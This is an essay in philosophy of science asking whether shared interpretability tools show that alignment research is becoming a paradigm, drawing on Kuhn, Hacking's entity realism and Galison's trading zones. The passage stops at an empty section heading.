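# Shared Tools and Infrastructure as Evidence That Alignment Research Is Forming a Paradigm

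## What a paradigm is and why shared tools might signal one

Alignment research is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and to find out when they do not. One branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, studies the inside of trained neural networks. Developers choose how a network learns, but training sets the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine what the network does, and interpretability researchers try to explain the result afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, sets two conditions for such work. It has to deal with the network's internal parts as well as its inputs and outputs, and it has to make causal claims, which researchers test by changing something inside the network and watching the output. Safety motivates many of these researchers,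 though some are simply curious about how networks work.

Laboratories doing this work now run experiments through many of the same open-source libraries, study the same openly available models, and download published sets of trained components instead of training their own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's methods and software, calls one of these libraries, TransformerLens, a key practical tool for experiments. *nnterp* (2025), which introduces a newer library, says that "as the field matured, specialized libraries emerged". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) finds that mechanistic interpretability "has begun to congeal into a genuine field", with principles, problems and methods that many of its members adopt, although disputes over method remain. Shared tools might support that conclusion, since their spread could mean that researchers increasingly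 agree on what they are studying. But researchers might also share them because they are free and save time.

### Inside a model

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. If h is the vector and ℓ the number of the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

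hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention heads have added their share. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because everything in it is a sum, they can ask how much each component put in, which is a large part of why transformers are workable objects of study at all. The numbers that the network computes along the way, in the residual stream or inside the heads and MLPs, are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

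The induction-head circuit shows how researchers use these terms. Barez and colleagues give it as one example of a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Suppose a model is given the text "Dana Okafor opened the meeting, and then Dana", with each name as one token. A good model will rate "Okafor" as a likely next word even if the full name never occurred in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this, though neither could do it alone. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Okafor" now records that it came after "Dana". At the second "Dana", the head in the later layer gives most of its weight to positions with that information and copies the token it finds there into the prediction.

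"Came after Dana" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space and measure how strongly it is present by projecting the activation vector onto that direction. Barez and colleagues also allow other geometric shapes, and they require that turning a feature up or down changes the related behaviour. Features and circuits are the obvious candidates for the field's research objects, the things its researchers take themselves to be studying.

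### Kuhn's account of how a science matures

The term "paradigm" in this sense comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's first sense, a paradigm is past scientific work that a community accepts as a model for further work. His examples "include law, theory, application, and instrumentation together", so instruments were part of the idea from the start. Newton's *Opticks* was such a model for eighteenth-century physicists studying light. They learned from it that light consists of particles, and they looked for the pressure those particles should exert.

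Before Newton, the study of light had no such model. One school took light to be particles coming off bodies, another a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another an interaction of that medium with something the eye gives out. Each school emphasized the phenomena it explained best and made ad hoc adjustments for the rest. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists, but every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and there was no standard set of methods or phenomena that all of them had to use or explain. Electricity in the early 1700s was in much the same state, with almost as many theories as leading experimenters, even though most of the experimenters read each other's work. People call a field in this state "pre-paradigmatic".

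Once a community has a paradigm, it can do what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. A puzzle has an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Someone solving a jigsaw puzzle, for example, must use every piece, plain side down, rather than make any picture they like. Scientists doing normal science stop arguing about foundations, write short papers that only colleagues can follow, and build specialised equipment for questions that would have looked absurdly narrow a generation earlier. Researchers studying electricity reached this point some time between 1740 and 1780, after most of them had accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory.

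If enough puzzles remain unsolved for long enough, or in a central enough part of the paradigm, the field enters a crisis. Scientists then propose many versions of the prevailing theory. By the early 1770s, there were almost as many versions of phlogiston theory, the old account of burning, as there were chemists working on gases. Scientists keep the failing paradigm until they have another to replace it, and Kuhn called this replacement a revolution. He also noticed that research in a crisis looks much like research before any paradigm, so competing schools could indicate either one. People can therefore look at the same disagreements in interpretability and call the field pre-paradigmatic or, as Sharkey (2025) prefers in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a field with an inherited paradigm and a crisis.

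Kuhn revised some of this in a 1969 postscript. A sympathetic reader had counted at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm" in the book, and Kuhn now proposed the term "disciplinary matrix" for the broad sense, which covers everything a community's members share that explains why they agree so readily. Its parts included formal laws such as f = ma, beliefs in particular models of the world, and values such as accuracy. He now accepted that early schools have paradigms too, and said that a field matures when its shared commitments become the kind that generate solvable puzzles. He also insisted that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners and only then to a subject, so anyone looking for a paradigm must first identify the group. A tool that every interpretability researcher uses could therefore point at most to a paradigm among interpretability researchers. Alignment research also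 includes people who study training methods or test behaviour from outside, and many of them may never use that tool.

### Three things a paradigm community shares

Kuhn's lists are too loose to measure anything with. Peter Galison, in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), gives a tighter version. Galison, a historian of physics who went on to object that experimenters and theorists often fail to fit the scheme, reads Kuhn as picking out a paradigm community by three criteria:

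- its members agree on what exists in their domain and how those things interact (ontology);
- they accept the same means of learning about those things (epistemology);
- they share an understanding of the basic laws (nomology).

This is close to the questions Kuhn thought a community must believe it has answered before effective research begins: what the fundamental entities are, how they interact, and which questions and techniques are legitimate.

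In interpretability, the ontological question is whether researchers agree that features and circuits exist and on what they are. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", which suggests that they may not. The epistemological question is what experiment would settle whether a circuit does what its discoverers say it does. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often accept a method because its results look plausible, and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. The nearest candidates for laws are probably the hypotheses that concepts correspond to directions in activation space and that networks encode more features than they have dimensions. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats both as unproven and describes the first as a useful approximation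 that holds in some settings.

Galison adds that a paradigm community has shared routes for circulating knowledge, such as preprints, conferences and journals. He treats these as social support for the three agreements, and they are easy to mistake for the agreements themselves. Interpretability has plenty of these routes. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a meeting at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that the previous edition drew over 600 people. The two built the new programme around a live debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches", so people evidently did not attend because they agreed on the field's purpose. Kuhn thought that new journals, societies and places in the curriculum used to accompany a field's first paradigm, but only until they became prestigious in themselves and people began to want them for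 that reason. People may now want software libraries for their prestige too.

### What Kuhn says about instruments

Kuhn's work supports inferring a paradigm from shared tools. He found that, below the level of laws and theories, scientists in a mature field hold "a multitude of commitments to preferred types of instrumentation" and to what counts as a legitimate use of an accepted instrument. He thought these commitments bind researchers as much as laws do. For example, when Hermann von Helmholtz brought physical experiments into physiology in the nineteenth century, physiologists resisted the idea that they could learn anything about their subject from such experiments.

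Kuhn argues that choosing an instrument carries commitments, partly because a reading means nothing without theory. Someone who builds a device to measure the wavelength of light has to show, from accepted optical theory, that its readings correspond to wavelengths in that theory. Otherwise colleagues may fairly conclude that the device has measured nothing. Physicists had recorded peaks in the scattering of electrons before anyone saw any significance in them. The peaks became measurements only after a theory predicted that matter moves in waves and experimenters redesigned the apparatus to fit that theory.

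Scientists who use an instrument also rely on expectations about what they will find with it. Chemists in the 1770s had a standard test for "the goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and from experience they expected any other gas to leave more. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both put the gas now called oxygen through this test, got a residue close to one volume and misidentified the gas. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no residue. In Kuhn's view, relying on the test had meant assuming that no gas could behave as oxygen does. This complicates treating shared tools as evidence of agreement, because the two chemists got matching results from the same procedure and were both wrong.

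A community with shared commitments will tend to share equipment, but it is riskier to infer shared commitments from shared equipment. The Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge, appeared in the 1740s, when electricians had no common theory, and Franklin's success in explaining it did much to give them one. So an instrument can come before agreement and help produce it. Kuhn also observed that people in a young field mostly collect whatever facts are easy to get. A free software library and a free model are about as easy to get as anything in science, so an immature field would adopt them as readily as a mature one.

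By a commitment, Kuhn means a shared view of what an instrument can legitimately be used to show. Two laboratories can run identical code and still disagree about what it can legitimately show.

### Use, coordination and convergence

A report that "everyone uses" some tool can therefore mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that many researchers run the tool. Download counts and citations can establish this kind of use, which is possible even if the users never read one another's work. A stronger claim is that researchers coordinate through shared tools or results, as when one laboratory publishes a set of trained components and another builds an experiment on them. Coordination requires some agreement about file formats and about which outputs to trust for the task. The claim that matters for a paradigm is convergence, which means that researchers agree on the objects they study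 and on what counts as knowing about them. These are the first two criteria in Galison's list, and agreement on laws would be a further step.

Kuhn himself supplies a case where researchers coordinated for decades without converging. In the first half of the nineteenth century, thanks to John Dalton's atomic theory, chemists shared the tools of constant proportions, multiple proportions and combining weights, but they still disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. The parallel with software is loose because these tools were laws and methods of calculation, not apparatus. But on Galison's criteria the chemists shared laws and a good deal of method without sharing an ontology, and their science did well. Kuhn did not count this against his theory. He replied that how much a community has to agree on depends on what it is trying to do.

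Alignment researchers are trying, among other things, to judge whether a powerful model is safe, and a dispute over whether features are real may be harder to live with in that work. Sharkey doubts that the label "pre-paradigmatic" makes much practical difference to researchers, but the degree of agreement it describes matters when deciding where to put people and money. Concentrating on a few tools could bring the fast, detailed progress that followed Franklin if those tools track real objects, but it could spread one mistake through every laboratory at once if they are merely convenient.

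## Hacking's argument that instruments can show a thing is real

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters can have good grounds for believing in something too small to see, even when they disagree about the theory of it or expect the current theory to fail. Kuhn, by contrast, argued that an instrument's reading means nothing without theory. That would make agreement about what an instrument detects no firmer than agreement about theory, and scientists keep replacing their theories. In *Experimental Questions*, Franklin (1993) credits Hacking with starting to correct a bias towards theory in the study of science. One of Franklin's examples of this bias is Kuhn's history of early quantum physics, which hardly mentions the experiments that led Max Planck to the quantum.

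In the long dispute about scientific realism, realists about theories think that successful theories are true or nearly true. Hacking defended a narrower position, entity realism, which holds that many of the unobservable things scientists talk about exist, whether or not anyone has a true theory of them. A prominent opponent, Bas van Fraassen, held that accepting a theory means believing only what it implies about observable things.

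### Spraying electrons

Hacking traced his realism to a conversation about an experiment. Physicists were looking for free quarks, which would carry a fraction of an electron's charge, on a niobium ball weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a gram. They changed the ball's charge gradually and watched where it passed from positive to negative. If the crossing came at a third of an electron's charge instead of at zero, a quark was probably present. Hacking wondered how they changed the charge. Sankey (2012) recounts in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* that a friend told Hacking they spray the ball with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

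"Them" means the electrons and positrons. Hacking's conclusion would stand even if the experiment never found a quark, because the physicists were already using electrons and positrons to investigate something more doubtful. In his view, a thing stops being hypothetical once people can use it in this way.

His longer example was PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists built to study the weak nuclear force. Its designers used gallium arsenide to line up the electrons' spins. Sidzińska notes in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* that researchers discovered this property of the material by chance, during an unrelated experiment. Hacking expected PEGGY II to keep working even if physicists had to rewrite their theory of the electron.

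People who build such machines do need to know something about electrons. Hacking called this knowledge "home truths", meaning modest generalizations about things like an electron's mass, charge and spin. Physicists with incompatible models of the electron can share them. Entity realists can cite home truths in answer to Alan Musgrave, who compared their position to believing in hobgoblins while having no beliefs about what hobgoblins are or do. Margaret Morrison made a better objection. She argued that home truths usually come embedded in larger theories, so it is unclear that anyone can hold them without also holding the theories.

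The spraying test is also very strict. Because of it, Hacking professed scepticism about black holes, which nobody can use for anything. Galison (1986), in a mostly admiring review of the book, objected that physicists have other ways of establishing that something exists. Carl Anderson photographed the track of a positron in 1932, and dozens of laboratories soon repeated the experiment, but many years passed before anyone could use positrons to investigate anything else. Physicists accepted the Z particle almost unanimously after experimenters in 1983 picked a few events out of the background using computer analysis and simulation. Sidzińska replies that manipulation was meant only as a sufficient condition for reality, so a thing that nobody can manipulate might still exist. That seems the right reply, but Hacking then needs another way to tell whether a thing is real before anyone has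 learned to use it, and his chapter on microscopes supplies one.

### Early microscopes

The chapter, *Microscopes*, is partly a history of an instrument that spread well before it was very useful. The technology hardly improved for a long time after Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century microscope, and little new knowledge followed the first excitement. The microscope became a toy for English ladies and gentlemen. It came with a box of mounted plant and animal specimens, which could cost more than the microscope itself. Buyers needed these slides because only an expert could put a drop of pond water under the lens and see anything.

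The trouble was largely in the lenses. Grinding a lens gives it a spherical surface, which does not bring all the light from one point to a single focus, so the point appears as a smear. Light of different colours also focuses at different distances, which can lay a blue blur over a sharp red image. In 1800, Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking thought this perfectly sensible, since microscopes then mostly showed artifacts, meaning things produced by the instrument or the preparation of the specimen. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were arguing over whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, belonged to living matter.

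Hacking judged that people discovered few memorable facts with microscopes before 1860. Better lenses helped after that, but he gave more of the immediate credit to the new aniline dyes, which made transparent tissue visible. Two earlier microscope owners with similar slides would presumably have seen much the same things, including the smears.

Hacking also concluded from this history that people need theory to make a microscope but "do not need theory to use one". Nobody understood how microscopes work until 1873, when Ernst Abbe showed that the image comes from interference between light that passes straight through the specimen and light that the specimen diffracts. Before then, microscopists had the wrong theory but rightly believed much of what they saw. Similarly, users of the field emission microscope, which produces pictures of large molecules, first thought they were looking at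 something like shadows. They trusted the pictures just as much after learning that they were looking at diffraction.

Hacking thought this confidence came mostly from practice rather than theory. Few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. But a biologist can push a tiny glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw, and watch the fluid come out where it should. With enough of this work, people learn which marks belong to the specimen and which don't. Users of interference microscopes, for example, learn to ignore the fringes around objects.

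This breaks with Kuhn less than it might seem. Kuhn's wavelength example was about the maker of a new device, and Hacking agreed that makers need theory. His own remark was about users of an instrument that many people had already debugged.

### The dense bodies and the grid

Practice does not help much when an instrument shows something nobody has seen before. Hacking's example came from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets. The dots are called dense bodies because they show up without staining. Biologists guessed that they might matter in the biology of blood, but the dots could equally have been artifacts of the microscope.

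Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, set out to check whether the dots were artifacts, and he expected to prove that they were. He fixed slices of platelet onto a microscopic metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then took slices with striking arrangements of dots, treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed them again under a fluorescence microscope. The letters identified the squares, so he could compare the same piece of the same cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of examining the finished pictures Skaer knew he was wrong.

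An electron microscope of this kind forms its image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope collects light that the specimen gives off. The two processes have almost nothing in common. In his argument from coincidence, Hacking wrote that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced identical arrangements of dots that were not in the cell.

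The argument supports a modest conclusion. Skaer did not need to know what dense bodies were, and he had no theory that predicted them. "Dense body" means only something that shows up in this way under an electron microscope. Some techniques did not show the dots, so the argument does not require every instrument to agree. Hacking added that the reasoning is not conclusive, just as someone who sees dark patches in the same spot on a hot road from several angles can be wrong to decide that they are puddles.

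Franklin points out that we need a theory of light and of microscopes to count two microscopes as different. He still thinks Hacking's argument works, because instruments built on different principles tend to have different sources of error, and unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce the same dots. That seems right for Skaer's two microscopes, whose physics was well understood. But Franklin's point qualifies Hacking's remark about theory, since someone can use either microscope without knowing optics but has to know how both work before treating their agreement as evidence.

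Hacking based another argument on the metal grid. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, letter the squares, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but under almost any microscope the viewer sees the same squares and letters as in the original drawing. Hacking said he knew the image was accurate "because we made the grid to be just that way". Anyone who doubted this would have to suppose that the shrinking process had failed and that a dozen kinds of microscope, working on unrelated principles, all happened to show a lettered grid anyway.

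Van Fraassen had said that we can see the moons of Jupiter through a telescope because we could in principle travel there and look, whereas nobody can shrink to the size of a microbe. Hacking replied that manufacturers routinely shrink visible objects to microscopic size.

Franklin calls this calibration, and lists it among several strategies that experimenters use when they have only one kind of apparatus. They check that the apparatus reproduces phenomena they already know about, and may also check that it reproduces an artifact they know to be there. The grid is limited as a calibration because a metal disc is much tougher than a cell. Most aniline dyes are poisonous, so a stained cell is usually dead and often damaged, and some of what the viewer sees may be damage. A microscope could therefore show every letter on the grid correctly and still mislead people about the tissue lying on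 it. Skaer's experiment is persuasive partly because he had both kinds of evidence in the same photographs.

### Is there an argument?

Hilary Putnam, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, suspected that Hacking had no argument for realism, only a psychological observation about what convinces people. Putnam was reminded of Samuel Johnson, who claimed to refute Bishop Berkeley by kicking a stone. Berkeley accepted that stones exist but thought that they, like everything else, ultimately consisted of minds and their impressions, and kicking a stone doesn't show otherwise.

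He also objected, more specifically, that the things we manipulate do not come with descriptions attached. A physicist can describe the same manipulation as acting on an electromagnetic field or as exerting delayed forces on distant matter, and succeeding at it does not show which description is right. This is probably Putnam's most useful point for anyone working in a laboratory, since he grants that the experimenter is manipulating something and asks what justifies calling it by a particular name.

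Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, takes up the question of what the argument could be and finds five candidates:

- Perhaps it would be a miracle if physicists could do so much with electrons and there were no electrons. Miller thinks this is strong, because it relies on a much more impressive kind of success than the false theories of the past enjoyed. It will not move people who reject inferring the truth of an explanation from its being the best one available.
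- Perhaps experimenters cannot do their work without treating electrons as real, and so must believe in them to be consistent. But then the rest of us need some reason to defer to experimenters, and a further reason to think that what we must rationally believe is true.
- Perhaps the existence of electrons is a necessary condition for the practice to be possible at all. Morrison's history of particle physics is awkward for this reading, since physicists used quarks to study a property called charm while they were still unconvinced that quarks existed.
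- Perhaps, as the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico thought, people know what they can make. This ties truth to human abilities, which realists usually refuse to do, and people often produce an effect reliably without understanding its causes.
- Perhaps there is no argument, and the laboratory simply puts the reality of electrons on display, as G. E. Moore held up his hands to prove that there is an external world.

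Miller thinks that the first three could support one another and that the last two fit badly with the rest.

Hacking seemed most anxious to avoid the first reading. He said that physicists already take electrons for granted when they design an instrument, so they don't infer that electrons exist from seeing it work. Sankey, following David Resnik, is unpersuaded. He reconstructs the argument this way: scientists believe that their instruments emit electrons, the experiments succeed, and the best explanation of the success is that electrons exist and the instruments do emit them. Miller adds that even if the physicists make no such inference, Hacking is still offering their success as a reason for someone else to believe in electrons.

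The critics seem to be right about this, but the damage is limited. Van Fraassen would not accept the inference, but everyone in Skaer's laboratory already made inferences of this kind and needed to know whether the dots were in the cell.

Sidzińska defends Hacking by denying that he needed the usual kind of argument. Hacking drew heavily on the pragmatist John Dewey, who rejected the idea that knowledge is a spectator's accurate copy of the world. If knowledge is the ability to act successfully, then the complaint about hidden inferences relies on a view of knowledge that Hacking did not hold. Sidzińska extends the point to ordinary technology. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache without knowing the chemistry is already treating ibuprofen as real.

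This explains why the charge bothered Hacking so little. But it shows only that people accept the things they use, which Putnam had already granted. Putnam wanted to know whether they are right to accept them.

### Things that people can spray but that may not exist

A more damaging objection is that experimenters might manipulate something successfully and still be wrong that it exists. Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, finds a class of examples in the physics of solids.

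In 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to build an amplifier out of a semiconductor. After someone misplaced one of the contacts, the device finally amplified a current, but only with the opposite polarity to the one they had planned. It behaved as though they were injecting positively charged particles. They could control the effect reliably, and it became the basis of the transistor. But physicists already knew that only electrons, which are negative, move freely in such a solid. Bardeen and Brattain were injecting "holes", places where an electron is missing. A hole moves through the electrons rather like a bubble through water, and it acts as if it had a positive charge.

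Physicists call holes, magnons and similar collective effects quasi-particles. In a magnet, the electrons' spins all point the same way, and a magnon is a slight wobble that spreads across all of them and reduces the total magnetization by as much as one reversed spin would. Experimenters have injected currents of quasi-particles with chosen spins from one material into another, and use spin-polarized currents to flip small magnets. By Hacking's standard, quasi-particles should be as real as electrons. Gelfert thinks they are not real entities, and that the experimenter is using the collective behaviour of some 10²³ electrons.

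Gelfert gives two reasons not to accept that quasi-particles are real. First, no particular set of electrons makes up a given quasi-particle, so the name could refer only to the whole mass of electrons in the sample, which also supports many other quasi-particles. Second, if anything we causally affect counts as an entity, then calling something real because we can manipulate it no longer tells us much.

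A similar worry comes from the history of chemistry. Sidzińska reports Hasok Chang's argument that Georg Ernst Stahl did, in a sense, manipulate phlogiston, since he transformed substances by what he took to be adding and removing it.

Sidzińska answers that something with causal powers was there in each case, or nothing would have happened. Success shows that the experimenter is manipulating something real, though the manipulation may be imprecise and affect several things at once. For example, Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths from childbed fever by making doctors wash "cadaveric particles" off their hands. He had no theory of infection, and the particles turned out to be bacteria.

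This position is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the slogan attractive. If physicists can spray something, then something is there, but they have to find out in some other way whether it is one thing and whether their name for it refers to what causes the effects they see. Gelfert relies heavily on the idea that only electrons and atoms really exist in a solid, and somebody could reasonably hold that a stable pattern among electrons is real too. But he does establish that control over an object does not by itself reveal what kind of object it is.

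### Self-vindication

Hacking himself later gave a reason for caution in "The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences", published in Andrew Pickering's collection *Science as Practice and Culture* (1992). By Franklin's account, Hacking sorted the ingredients of laboratory work into ideas (such as questions, theories and models of the apparatus), things (such as the target, the tools and the detectors) and marks (the data and their analysis). When these do not fit together, researchers can adjust any of them, for example by changing the theory, rebuilding the detector or deciding that some of the data are noise. In Hacking's view, a mature laboratory science is stable because its theories and equipment have developed together until they are "mutually self-vindicating".

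According to *Explaining the success of science*, critics of realism see no mystery in an experimenter's success at manipulating things, because people design and calibrate apparatus so that it will give consistent results.

Pickering's favourite case was another search for free quarks. Giacomo Morpurgo used a modern version of the apparatus with which Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge, and at first he found charges of every size. After he tinkered with it and moved two metal plates further apart, he began to find only whole multiples of the electron's charge. He did some theoretical work, decided that the apparatus was now working properly and reported no sign of quarks. Pickering took this to show how an experimenter adjusts the apparatus, the theory of the apparatus and the theory of the phenomenon until all three agree.

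Franklin thinks Pickering overstated the theory's role. Physicists had known since Millikan that fractional charges, if there were any, must be extremely rare. An apparatus that could not find whole charges was therefore bad at measuring charge, whatever anyone believed about quarks. Morpurgo had reason to trust his apparatus once it found whole charges. So adjusting an instrument until it gives the expected answer can be good practice, as long as that answer is already known to be correct and the experimenter then uses the instrument on something else.

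Stopping the search for errors at the expected answer is riskier when that answer is the one in question. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio, a magnetic property of the electron, and stopped looking for errors when they got a value of 1, which their model of orbiting electrons predicted. The measurement was important enough that many others repeated it, and they eventually agreed on a value that contradicted the prediction. Laboratories can therefore correct a mistaken agreement between theory and equipment, but in this case it took a lot of work by people who were prepared to get a different answer.

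Self-vindication matters for the argument from coincidence because it makes some agreements less surprising. If two laboratories use the same kind of microscope, stain and method of analysis, all developed together, they are likely to share artifacts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a structure is real. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed in this way when they got matching results from the same test of air. Skaer's two microscopes were less likely to share an artifact.

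### Three tests

Hacking's examples suggest three tests for whether an instrument shows its users something real, though he did not reduce his view to a checklist.

1. Independent instruments agree. The instruments should work on different principles, and their users should know enough about them to say what errors they might share.
2. The instrument recovers structure that people planted. It counts for more when the planted structure resembles what they hope to find, since a microscope that works on metal may still mislead them about tissue.
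3. People can use the object to find out about something else. After Gelfert, this has to mean that something is there with the causal powers they are relying on, which may not be the single thing they have named.

A research object could pass one of these tests and fail another. Dense bodies passed the first before anyone knew what they did, and holes pass the third, although Gelfert denies that they exist. The tests do not require the object to be physical, so researchers can also apply them to a feature or circuit in a neural network.

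None of the tests depends on how many people use the instrument. Wide use can help indirectly, because more users have more chances to notice an artifact or try a second method, but it does not guarantee that anyone will. Most owners of a microscope that came with its own box of slides had little reason to look at anything else.

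## How groups can share tools without sharing a theory

Hacking defended experimenters against philosophers who cared only about theory. Galison, in *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his history *Image and Logic* (1997), agreed that experimenters have their own ways of deciding what is real, but thought that theorists and instrument makers do too. He therefore had to explain how people with such different standards work together. His answer is probably the best reason to doubt that a shared tool shows a shared theory. However, sociologists who studied a museum and a group of cancer laboratories found cases where people who adopted a tool also took on more of its makers' commitments.

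### Three subcultures of physics

Galison divides twentieth-century physics into theory, experiment and instrument making. Each had its own journals and conferences, and graduate schools often admitted students as either experimenters or theorists. Enrico Fermi contributed to both theory and experiment when he was young, and physicists admire him partly because so few people have done so since.

Experimenters and theorists also have different grounds for belief. Experimenters believe in an effect when it persists after they change the sample or the temperature. Theorists believe in something when they cannot get rid of it in their equations. If they leave out a particle, the probabilities stop making sense, or if they split a term in two, charge is no longer conserved. Theorists accept black holes, despite Hacking's doubts, because black holes keep appearing in the equations even after enormous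 changes to the theory of matter.

Galison was mainly interested in when these groups change their minds. In his picture, which he calls intercalated, the breaks in theory, experiment and instruments usually happen at different times. The logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s, thought that observations accumulate without interruption while theories come and go. Kuhn and his allies thought that a change of theory changes the observations too, so that a revolution breaks the whole science at once. When quantum mechanics overturned physical theory in 1926 and 1927, however, experimenters went on doing spectroscopy and measuring specific heats much as before. They had a practical reason, since someone who wants to test a radically new theory will use the instruments they trust most.

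Galison hoped this would explain why physics holds together through its revolutions, but at first it made the problem worse. Kuhn had argued that people on either side of a revolution cannot fully translate each other's terms, which philosophers call incommensurability. But theorists and experimenters working at the same time also met Kuhn's tests for separate communities, since they often disagreed about what exists and how to show it. By that reasoning, physicists could understand their own colleagues no better than they understood their predecessors. And if the layers cannot communicate, continuity in one does not support another. In a later essay, Galison recalled wanting something like a New England stone wall and getting "fragile, delaminating plywood".

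### Trading without agreeing

He found a solution in anthropology. The anthropologist Michael Taussig had described peasants in Colombia's Cauca Valley who secretly baptized banknotes. A godparent hides a peso note in one hand while the priest baptizes a child, and the note is supposed to receive the baptism and the child's name. When the owner later spends the note and quietly calls it by name three times, it is supposed to come back with other notes. A landowner who sells eggs for that note thinks of it as ordinary money, so the buyer and seller agree on the price but have incompatible ideas about what the note is.

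Galison calls a setting like this a trading zone. Its main feature is what he calls incomplete coordination, in which the parties agree that they can exchange one thing for another but need not agree on what either thing is for or means. In physics, theorists trade predictions for experimental results. A theorist may be convinced that a particle exists because the theory's central principles require it, while an experimenter may treat the same prediction as one more curious hypothesis to check the next time the data-analysis program runs.

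Galison tested this on the concept of mass, one of Kuhn's favourite examples of a term that changed its meaning in a revolution. In the early twentieth century, the experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer used electric and magnetic fields to measure the mass of very fast electrons. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, though they disagreed about whether the electron changed shape as it moved. Albert Einstein started from clocks and rulers instead and did not try to derive mass from electromagnetism. Yet all three accepted that the measurements were relevant to their theories. Lorentz said that Kaufmann's results refuted his hypothesis and that he would have to give it up. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but he designed a version of his own.

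So people with different concepts of mass agreed about the apparatus closely enough for one of them to concede defeat. Their description of the experiment still relied on plenty of theory, as Galison grants. They shared the part they needed to compare predictions with photographic plates, and went on disagreeing about the rest.

### The number n₃

Galison's smallest trading zone consisted of one number. Since the late nineteenth century, geometers had been trying to count how many curves of a given type fit on a certain kind of surface. They knew there were 2,875 curves of degree one and, from 1986, that there were 609,250 of degree two. Two Norwegian mathematicians then used a cheap computer to count the curves of degree three, and had a result by 1990.

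Meanwhile some string theorists, physicists who model particles as tiny strings, had found that they could get such numbers from calculations about one string scattering off another. The mathematicians tried to dismiss them. The physicists responded by offering n₃, n₄ and everything up to n₁₀ within hours. The two values for n₃ were:

- physicists: 317,206,375
- mathematicians: 2,682,549,425

As Galison tells it, each group found almost everything about the other's approach incomprehensible. They had different methods, objects and vocabularies, but they could see that their two numbers could not both be right. Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program, corrected it and got the physicists' answer.

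This trade between groups without a common theory also produced good evidence, because two methods with almost nothing in common had given the same nine-digit number. A similar coincidence persuaded Hacking that the dots in blood platelets were real. Whole numbers are unusually easy to compare, though. With most scientific results, two groups have to interpret what they found before they can tell whether they disagree.

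### Rules without the theory behind them

In the early 1960s, the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write a textbook on quantum field theory and ended up with two. They wrote the first volume (1964) for experimenters and students, and the second (1965) for theorists.

The first volume teaches readers to calculate with Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and the points where lines meet represent interactions. Each part of a diagram corresponds to a factor in a formula. For example, an internal line for a meson with no spin, with momentum q and mass μ, contributes

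i / (q² − μ² + iε)

where ε is a small positive number. To find out how likely a process is, the reader draws the diagrams for it, writes down the factors, integrates and solves. Bjorken and Drell wanted to put these methods into the "bag of tricks" of physicists who were not specialists in field theory. This was not a simplified book in the usual sense, since some of its calculations are more elaborate than the proofs in the second volume.

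The first volume leaves out most of the reasons why the rules work. It contains no general proof that the calculations give finite answers at every level of accuracy. It also postulates that particles such as electrons obey the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two of them from occupying the same state, while the second volume derives the principle from more basic assumptions.

The two volumes even give different accounts of what exists. In the experimenters' volume, ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle. In the theorists' volume, it stands for a field of operators that can create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. An experimenter and a theorist could therefore use the same procedure to calculate how a photon recoils from an electron, and get the same answer, while meaning different things by ψ. Bjorken and Drell suggested that the rules might outlast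 the field theory that justified them.

Physical instruments can also be shared without the context of their original use. After the Second World War, American military censors declassified nearly all electronic instruments because they were confident that a radar oscillator on its own would not reveal how it had been used in a radar or weapons programme. Physicists could then use such oscillators in experiments unrelated to radar.

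### From a trade to a discipline

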